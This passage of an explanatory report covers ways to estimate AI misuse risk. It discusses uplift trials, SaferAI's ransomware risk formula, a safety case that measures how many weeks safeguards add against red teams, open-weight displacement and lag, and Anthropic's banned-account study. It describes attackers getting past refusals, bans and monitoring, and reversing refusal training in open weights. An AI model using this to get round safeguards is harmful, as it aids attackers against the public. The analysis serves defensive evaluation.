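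The internet group had the same limits, so random assignment still gives a fair estimate of how much models helped people like these. But models might not help a determined person by the same amount. Determined people would also succeed more often without a model, and this can change what a ratio means. If novices go from 5% to 7%, a model has made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed and added 2 successes per 100 attempts. If determined people go from 50% to 70%, the ratio is the same but the model has added 20 successes per 100 attempts.

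The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to hide what they were doing. The researchers simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one continuous process. So even the 5% or 6% who finished had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a model more would have helped people succeed. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and that earlier experience with biology or AI did not clearly change how much the models helped. They could examine only this task because too few people completed the others, and 153 people are not many for comparing subgroups. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices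 who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding settles whether more use helps, because keen people may both ask more questions and work more carefully, while others may ask more questions because they are failing.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, but they could imitate a real attacker's circumstances more closely than they have. They could pay participants for success, give them several months, and train them thoroughly in using the models. They could also recruit people with the background of a more worrying actor, such as the radicalised graduate researcher in Zhang's taxonomy. It is unfortunate that the largest laboratory trial excluded trained biologists, because they need less help than undergraduates to reach a dangerous level.

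### Trials with 2026 models

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The graders in Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 only estimated the time saved.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the company Reflection, describes a small trial of a newer model. Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus that could be used as a weapon, with help from either a pre-release version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The models had aliases so that participants would not know which one they were using. Reflection scored the plans for 14 elements that a successful protocol should contain, and used the results as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk. It acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that the study involved no laboratory work.

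Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to release Beam, since people can already use Kimi K3. But a small trial is almost useless for finding a difference between the two models. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with only the internet, 15% with an existing model and 17% with a new one. Researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the new model's advantage over the internet, and about 5,750 in each group to have the same chance of detecting its advantage over the existing model. A trial with a handful of participants will nearly always find no significant difference between the two models, whether or not the new one is slightly more dangerous.

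The trial could still have revealed a very large difference between the two models, and the plans may show where each model helps. The trial cannot show whether either model would have avoided the bad laboratory advice that held people back in 2025. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

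## Estimating risk across many actors

Uplift trials do not measure how many people try to cause harm, how often they try or how much damage each success does. In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, published a method for combining these three quantities with the chance of success in one estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyber attacks.

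### The formula

The method multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all required steps succeed × harm per success

The result is an average, so the harm in a particular year may be much higher or lower. A model may increase the number of actors by making an attack possible for people who lacked the skill, or by making it seem worth the effort. It may also increase the attempts each actor makes by doing slow work quickly, although criminals may limit their attempts to avoid police attention. SaferAI estimates these two factors separately because a model affects them for different reasons. Harm per success is the victims' loss, which can be far greater than the attackers' gain. Anthropic adds up the components of its risk score, but these factors are multiplied, so a single factor near zero keeps the total small.

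The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step. Each probability has to be estimated for attackers who have completed the earlier steps, because those attackers are not typical. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete any step 90% of the time, while the other half complete any step 10% of the time. The average chance across all attackers is 50% at each step, and multiplying those averages puts the chance of completing a five-step attack at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because the skilled half complete all five steps 59% of the time. Nine in ten of the attackers who reach the second step are skilled, so the average chance there is 82%. In the cyber study, experts therefore estimate the chance of success at each step assuming that the attacker has succeeded at the one before.

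### A worked example

The table shows an invented case in which a new model changes three of the four factors.

| | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |
| Expected yearly harm | $2 million | $8.1 million | 4.05 times |

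Without the model, 400 attempts lead to 20 successes. With it, 900 attempts lead to 81. Harm rises by a factor of 4.05 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.8), although no single factor doubles. An uplift trial would measure only the change in the success rate. An evaluator who relied on it would predict $3.6 million of harm, less than half the correct figure.

How much each factor contributes to the increase depends on the order in which the factors change. The success rate adds $1.6 million if it rises first, but $3.6 million if it rises last. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the increases, which don't depend on the order. On this measure, the success rate accounts for 42% of the rise in the example, and the other two factors account for 29% each.

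One scenario in the cyber study applies the same calculation, with more realistic figures, to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Without AI, the study assumes that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success. This gives 128 successes and $102 million of harm a year. Ransoms account for only about a fifth of the harm, since roughly 30% of victims pay, and the rest is the cost of recovery.

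The researchers checked these figures against what criminals are known to earn. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Across everyone thought to work in the business, this comes to around $600 million, compared with the $813 million that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but this is only weak evidence for the separate factors, because twice as many attacks with half the chance of success would produce the same income.

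### Choosing scenarios and indicators

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Combining the types of actor, target and attack could give 560 scenarios in cyber security alone. SaferAI keeps those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI, and drops near-duplicates. This left nine for the cyber study, ranging from amateurs who send deceptive emails to a leading state that steals weapons designs.

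Next, the researchers divide each scenario into the four factors and the attack into steps, using the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They decided against full attack trees because no single network represents every target and the experts would have had too many branches to estimate. Narrow steps are easier to think about, but listing them can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole.

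The calculation also depends on whether an attacker can try more than one method. If two independent methods have a 30% and a 20% chance of working and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06, or 44%. If a failed attempt would expose the attacker, so that only one attempt is possible, the chance of success is 30% at best.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the harm that would occur if attackers made no real use of AI. The researchers use police reports, company surveys and past cases, then ask a specialist to review the figures. To test this review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one test of one person. Even a good reviewer can't supply data that nobody has, and there are gaps in the data because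 criminals rarely publish their failures and many victims conceal attacks.

The fourth step is to choose what SaferAI calls key risk indicators, which are measurements of a model that experts can use to judge how much it would help. Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Uplift trials would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the models tested. With a benchmark, experts can also consider a model that does not exist yet by assuming it can solve tasks that current models fail.

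The cyber study considered two dozen benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies have offered rewards. Both fit some parts of an attack much better than others. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate how well criminals would negotiate a ransom, mainly because it includes tasks on encryption. They acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

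### Turning benchmark scores into estimates

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for models of different abilities. SaferAI shows them a benchmark task and asks them to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model would complete a certain step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark performance to the factor.

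In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried this on a single step, in which a criminal group creates and installs malicious software. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They estimated that the models of the time would raise it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Seven experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop. The researchers excluded two people's answers because those two had misunderstood what they were estimating.

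The cyber study gave its experts much more time. They made their estimates individually, discussed them as a group, and then revised them individually. The discussion gave them a chance to share evidence and notice when they had read a question differently, but they did not have to agree. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of ability.

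Applying the answers to a real model requires a further approximation, because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from a system that had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would raise the total to 120, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

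The system had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were asked about a more consistent but less capable system than the real one. If an attack depends on one difficult skill that the real system has, experts relying on this approximation could easily miss the danger. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is imperfect.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

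The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the experts' estimates while preserving their uncertainty. The researchers turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution, which describes how likely the expert considers each possible value. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. In the ransomware scenario it did this 100,000 times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty about the total.

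Multiplying the most likely value of each factor would be simpler, but it usually gives too low an average, because many of the ranges extend further above that value than below it. For quantities such as the number of actors, the method uses a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If a is 5, b is 105 and m is 10, the average is 25, two and a half times the most likely value. Multiplying the highest values would give too high an estimate, since the factors are unlikely to all be that high at once.

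The simulation uses one expert's estimates at a time because people who expect a large effect on one factor may expect it on others too. Suppose one expert thinks a model will double both the number of attempts and the success rate, while another expects no change. The first expects four times the current harm and the second expects the same harm as now, so the average is 2.5 times. Averaging their answers to each question first would give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times, and would hide their disagreement.

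### What the cyber study found

The researchers approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the process takes so long, these nine worked on only the ransomware scenario for smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, all played by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One human expert then checked all their estimates for implausible values.

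In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for amateurs who use deceptive emails to redirect payments, because a model can help them research their victims and write convincing messages. Otherwise, the attackers' capability was not clearly related to how much harm AI added. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so an evaluator who measured only the success rate would often have missed much of it.

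The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state, where the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But some of the fall occurred because the experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the earlier example, the values 5, 10 and 105 gave an average of 25. If a simulated expert raised the most likely value to 11 but gave a range of 5 to 17, the average would be only 11. The estimated harm would fall by more than half, even though the expert had predicted a slightly worse attack. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

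The table shows some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so 90% of the simulated results lie between them.

| | Best AI of October 2025: low | Most likely | High | AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks: low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 | 5 | 18 | 64 |
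| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | $0.38 million | $0.76 million | $1.5 million |
| Total yearly harm | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely total nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the uncertainty within each level is far larger. The high figure is about 200 times the low one for the AI of October 2025, and nearly 100 times for the more capable AI. Models have become much better at cyber attacks since the study, so the columns on the right may now be more relevant.

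The study measures uplift by comparing averages, which the high results pull upwards. The similarity between the $103 million figure and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the first is the most common result of a simulation and the second comes from multiplying best guesses.

### Where human and simulated experts disagreed

Only the ransomware scenario had estimates from both people and simulated experts. The simulated probabilities for the steps of the attack were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never differed by more than 15%. But for quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage done, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

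These differences multiply too. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the harm per success are each 54% lower than the human experts', their estimate of total harm will be about a tenth as large. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the harm in the other eight scenarios, but a comparison on one scenario isn't enough to establish this.

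The five characters played by one model also agreed with one another more than the people did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because their answers all come from the same training data. They sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too.

The human experts made mistakes as well. One gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Those whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges, but only some did. Only nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and they may differ from those who declined. Still, their reasons for disagreeing were often informative. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware criminals, because the main obstacle is being accepted by an established operation,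 one of which had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, especially in places where the police are weak.

### Whether the figures are useful

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and recommend against using the exact figures for decisions at present. They published the figures anyway because specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people can both say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware when one expects a 20% rise and the other a tenfold rise. If they estimate each factor, they may find that they agree about the technology but disagree about how criminal groups recruit, a question that researchers could investigate.

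In a ransomware scenario, human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing each step. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no such limit. Even so, AI evaluators spend most of their effort on whether a model can complete a step, and better tests of that would not settle how many people will attack or how often.

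The warning is justified too. If a regulator had decided that a model may add no more than $1 billion a year to this type of crime, it could not tell from a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion whether the model was acceptable, even before subtracting the baseline. The researchers think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. That is reasonable in principle, because an error in the baseline number of criminals affects the estimates with and without AI equally and largely cancels out. But eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, and the way those experts described their uncertainty may have reversed the direction of at least one result, so I would be cautious even about the ranking of the scenarios.

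The method also treats the factors as independent, although a change in one can cause a change in another. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about the method, noted that attacks may increase sharply when they become profitable, and that defenders who lose enough money will improve their defences. The reply accepted that the assumption is limiting. In the invented example, if the higher success rate attracted 600 actors instead of 300, the expected harm would be $16.2 million instead of $8.1 million. If there were still 300 actors but defenders cut the success rate from 9% to 6%, it would be $5.4 million. The cyber study does not model such responses. It also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI, so effective safeguards would lower its estimates.

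Experts who picture a typical attack will miss most of the harm if it comes from rare disasters. If 99 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million, 11 times the cost of a typical attack. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks of this kind and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes a similar approach to one type of disaster, self-spreading software that destroys data, like WannaCry and NotPetya.

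An advantage of numerical predictions is that events can contradict them. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses barely change, the model is probably wrong somewhere. Smaller effects will be hard to see in crime statistics. One survey found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and a change of that size could hide the near-doubling of harm in the ransomware scenario. SaferAI also hopes to register predictions before uplift trials begin and compare them with the results.

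The formula is hardest to apply to attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a nuclear facility, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the new number of attackers directly. SaferAI has so far tested its method in depth only on cyber attacks. It believes the method can extend to biological weapons, where the rarity of past attacks at least limits how high the baseline can be.

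## Accounting for safeguards and for attackers who adapt

SaferAI's cyber estimates leave out safeguards. Someone who tries to misuse a commercial model will meet refusals and filters and may lose their account, so the product usually carries less risk than the unprotected model. How much less depends on how attackers respond. Some will give up at the first refusal, some will keep trying until they get an answer, and others will switch to another model. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests in a test could therefore prevent nearly all of the harm or almost none of it.

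### Measuring safeguards in weeks

One way to account for the attacker's response is to measure how much time safeguards add to an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how a developer could do this. It uses the example of an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause a serious harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a stated threshold.

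The calculation covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes people who ask a few questions out of curiosity. The calculation also excludes experts, criminal groups and states, so the developer must argue separately that its model would not add much risk through them.

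In an invented example, 100 people would like to cause a certain harm, which takes 12 weeks of work without AI. Only 10 of them would spend that long on it, but 18 would do it if it took 9 weeks, and 40 if it took 4. A new model saves 8 weeks, and its safeguards add back 5.

| | Weeks needed | People willing, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 12 | 10 |
| Model without safeguards | 12 − 8 = 4 | 40 |
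| Model with safeguards | 4 + 5 = 9 | 18 |

The unprotected model would add 30 people, and the safeguards stop 22 of them. The developer could truthfully say that its safeguards remove almost three quarters of the added risk, while a critic could point out that the protected model still raises the number of people willing by 80%, from 10 to 18.

If the safeguards added 8 weeks or more, using the model would take at least as long as working without it, and the number would return to 10. Even perfect safeguards couldn't reduce it further, because those 10 people don't need the model. The benefit also depends heavily on how patient people are. If 35 people, rather than 18, were willing to spend 9 weeks, the same safeguards would stop only 5 of the additional 30.

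### The full calculation

The example treats everyone who puts in the time as equally likely to succeed. Clymer and colleagues instead use a curve that gives a novice's chance of success after any amount of time. Their calculation is a narrower version of the general risk formula:

Yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over the different amounts of time that novices would spend. The developer calculates the yearly risk with the protected model and with no model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

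Safeguards delay each point on the success curve. Suppose a novice makes 5 useful requests a day to an unprotected model, reaching 100 requests in 20 days. If getting past safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. A novice who gives up after 40 days would therefore reach that chance of success only if the model were unprotected.

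The developer gets the 30-day figure from a red team, whose members try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer against what the unprotected model would have provided, and records how many requests each member has fulfilled after a given amount of time. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer lets members continue and adds the time a ban would have taken from them to their totals. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to regain access. If that takes three days and the developer would have banned a member four times, it adds 12 days to that member's total.

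The developer tests the safeguards before release and holds the model back if the estimated risk is above the threshold. After release it keeps testing, because people may discover weaknesses that the red team missed. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model. The safety case combines the test results with these commitments.

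### How far the assumptions hold

The safety case requires red team members to be more competent on average than the novices they represent, and to have at least the same resources. An outside reviewer can check this fairly easily by looking at the members' qualifications, their hours and whether the developer pays them enough to make a real effort. Clymer and colleagues recommend large rewards for success and no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. A developer could also give ordinary novices the same harmless proxy requests and see whether the red team does better.

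But a red team that is better than the average novice can still miss a weakness, because far more people try after release. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of finding a general weakness. A red team of 50 has about a 5% chance of finding it, while among 10,000 users somebody almost certainly will. That person may not want to cause harm but may tell others. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep looking for weaknesses that other people have shared.

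It is much harder to check whether the sample of requests is representative. Threat modelling experts write the requests to cover each stage of the pathway, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards shouldn't see these requests, or it might protect the model only against them. But nobody has a reliable record of what successful attackers ask. Logs from banned accounts help, but they omit attackers the developer failed to notice. If the experts miss a route on which the safeguards add only 1 week, the task in the earlier example would take 5 weeks by that route, and the developer would still report 9 weeks.

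Attackers may also change what they ask. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model, and will only take longer. A more sensible attacker would use the model only where it saves more time than the safeguards add. Suppose that 5 of the 8 weeks saved come from questions on which the safeguards add only 1 week. An attacker who used the model for those questions alone would finish in 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 weeks, one week sooner than the developer expects.

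A developer can partly test the assumption that it can respond within a month by rehearsing the withdrawal of a hosted model. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary. In one simulation, they suppose that all the safeguards suddenly stop working, and find that the average yearly risk takes three months to pass the threshold. A month therefore looks short enough to keep the average below the threshold, but somebody may succeed sooner. In the invented example, the task takes four weeks without safeguards, so a person who starts on the day the safeguards fail could finish before the developer has to act.

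The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. If a weakness circulates privately for two months, a response that takes another month uses up the whole margin in the simulation. Developers can't rehearse noticing a weakness that others are keeping secret. For harms that take only a few days, the developer probably couldn't respond in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

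How much time would-be attackers are willing to spend is probably even harder to estimate than what they would request. Researchers can't survey people planning a biological attack, and those who gave up early have usually left no trace. Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts a year, so the calculation leaves out anyone who tries only because a model has made the harm look achievable. If a model reduced the work to ten days, the definition of an attempt would exclude even the people who succeeded in that time. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. However, values that are too cautious would produce repeated false alarms.

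The safety case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence for many of its claims, including the one about representative requests. It describes the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Outside evidence cannot yet fill the gap, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The calculation is still useful because it identifies what a developer needs to find out. A company that reports only the percentage of requests its filter blocks has not estimated how many people the filter would stop.

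### When a blocked actor goes elsewhere

*Displacement* happens when a safeguard stops someone from using one model and they turn to a less protected one, such as another company's product or an open-weight model. Clymer and colleagues consider only the developer's own model, so a full estimate also has to include the alternatives.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, an open-weight model without working safeguards cuts the task to 7 weeks, and that 24 people would spend that long. Nobody would choose the protected model, which takes 9 weeks, if the open one is just as easy to obtain. The table shows how many people would be willing to spend the time needed with different alternatives available.

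| Best open-weight alternative | New model not released | New model with safeguards | New model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 40 |
| Cuts the task to 7 weeks | 24 | 24 | 40 |
| Cuts the task to 4 weeks | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the 7-week alternative, the safeguards stop 16 people instead of 22. The protected model also adds no risk, because everyone who would use it already has a faster alternative. Once an open-weight model cuts the task to 4 weeks, the new model's safeguards make no difference to the number of people willing to attempt the task.

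The last row doesn't by itself justify dropping safeguards, because it holds only if everyone knows about the alternative and can use it equally well. Some people will give up before they find it. A developer that blocks a suspicious user can also report them to the police, whereas nobody may be watching a model on a private computer. Displacement can therefore make attackers harder to detect even when it doesn't change how many there are.

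Much of a developer's protection disappears when it publishes a model's weights. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), by Isabella Duan and colleagues, describes five current practices. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, use later training to shape the model's behaviour, monitor use, and control who has access. They can also evaluate the model before release and use the results to choose the other protections.

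Monitoring and access control work only while the developer runs the model. Refusal training stays in the published weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) warns that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. Data filtering may last longer, but Clymer and colleagues consider its effectiveness an open question, partly because the same knowledge often has legitimate uses. Evaluation before release therefore matters most for an open-weight model.

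### How far open-weight models lag behind

If safeguards on the best closed models delay attackers only until an open-weight model catches up, the length of the lag matters a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the leading models since January. It combined many benchmarks into a single index and, for each day, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

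This test favors open-weight models, because a model can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also says the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's main estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months than four.

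An average over many abilities may not describe the one an attacker needs. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter lag came from tests of separate skills, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed its newer estimate of 6 to 7 months. These figures are broadly similar, but none measures the lag in biology or chemistry. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in OpenAI's worst-case study, scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge, so there was hardly any lag to rely on there.

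Models can also improve a lot in a few months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. But two closed models released in April 2026 had already made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so they could take much longer to catch up next time.

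The delay is more useful if defenders act during it. Suppose 100 new would-be attackers appear each year, and for four months safeguards keep the share willing to try at 24% instead of 40%. This prevents about five attempts. If software companies repair the relevant weaknesses during those months, they may also stop many later attempts. A company that needs six months to install the repairs will still be vulnerable when the four months end. Epoch's page also lists an October report in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, well within the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, although researchers ran the test.

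### Who is delayed

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) shows that the value of a delay depends on which actors have alternatives. A state or a rich criminal group might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average to obtain an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. If the chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, withholding the model will still be holding back about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders after one year.

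Commey treats opportunistic attackers differently. They have few ways to get a substitute, so withholding a model keeps nearly all of them from using its abilities. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter them. The average times are illustrative assumptions, but the distinction usefully corrects the table above, in which everyone switches models with equal ease.

It is uncertain how well the distinction will hold for novices. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes enough resources and expertise to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. But renting access to such a model avoids much of that expense. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated cyber attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85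 with closed Claude models. A novice who can find and use a rental service is delayed mainly by the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, while one who can't may be delayed much longer.

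## Comparing predicted misuse with recorded misuse

Developers can check some of these predictions against what people have already tried to do with their models. They ban accounts for misuse, investigate some of them, and occasionally publish what they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic, is an unusually detailed study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

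### What the banned accounts did

Anthropic summarized each account's activity, and the researchers matched the methods in each summary to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 goals in the catalogue. Half the accounts used Claude for at least 16 techniques.

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mainly malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

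These figures partly agree with the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which preparing malicious software took the largest share of an attack's resources. But the survey associated avoiding detection mainly with the two stages that took the fewest resources, while in Anthropic's records it was the most common goal. This supports the complaint that evaluators have tested the ability to avoid detection too little. The records are weaker evidence about harm, because they show what attackers asked for but not which answers made an attack succeed.

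### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. The Anthropic score adds these parts because it is meant to show which cases deserve attention, and a zero for one part may only mean that the investigators don't know something or that the harm has not happened yet. SaferAI's formula multiplies its factors instead, because an attack that lacks a necessary ingredient will fail.

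The table shows the difference for three invented accounts, with each part scored from 0 to 1 and given equal weight. The first two accounts follow examples that Guru and colleagues use to defend their choice.

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who creates a working attack tool by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware and no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
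| Criminal with middling scores throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Multiplying would lead the investigators to ignore the first two accounts, although both show that the model can produce something dangerous. The disadvantage of adding, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 60 is not twice as likely to cause harm as one that scores 30, so the scores are unsuitable for calculating expected harm.

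### The rise in higher-risk accounts

The share of accounts scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers increasingly use models for work inside a victim's network as well as for preparation. Some changes in technique fit this explanation. For example, searching for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common, while developing attack tools became 12% less common. But these changes are small compared with the rise in scores.

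The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their choice of accounts could matter too, since they included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. Suppose Anthropic banned 400 accounts in each half of the year, and 134 of them, or 33.5%, were medium risk or higher both times. If half of the 266 low-risk accounts in the second period had too little detail to include, the higher-risk share would be 134 out of 267, or 50%. Most of the reported rise would then appear even though attackers had not changed. There is no evidence that this happened, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

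### Skill and risk

In the study, technical skill was a surprisingly poor guide to the rest of the risk score. Skill is normally part of the score, so the researchers removed it before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is about 0.08, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

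This fits SaferAI's estimates, in which an attacker's capability was not clearly related to how much harm AI added. It is also a reason for evaluators not to rank threats mainly by the attacker's skill. However, it does not show that skilled and unskilled attackers do similar amounts of damage. The score includes the model's contribution, which may well be larger for people who can do less by themselves, and this would weaken the correlation even if skilled attackers caused far more harm. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding a ban, so many of them could be missing from the data.

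Moving through a victim's network was the best sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Here too, the result is partly due to the scoring method, which gives this kind of activity a lot of weight.

### An attack that the catalogue could not distinguish

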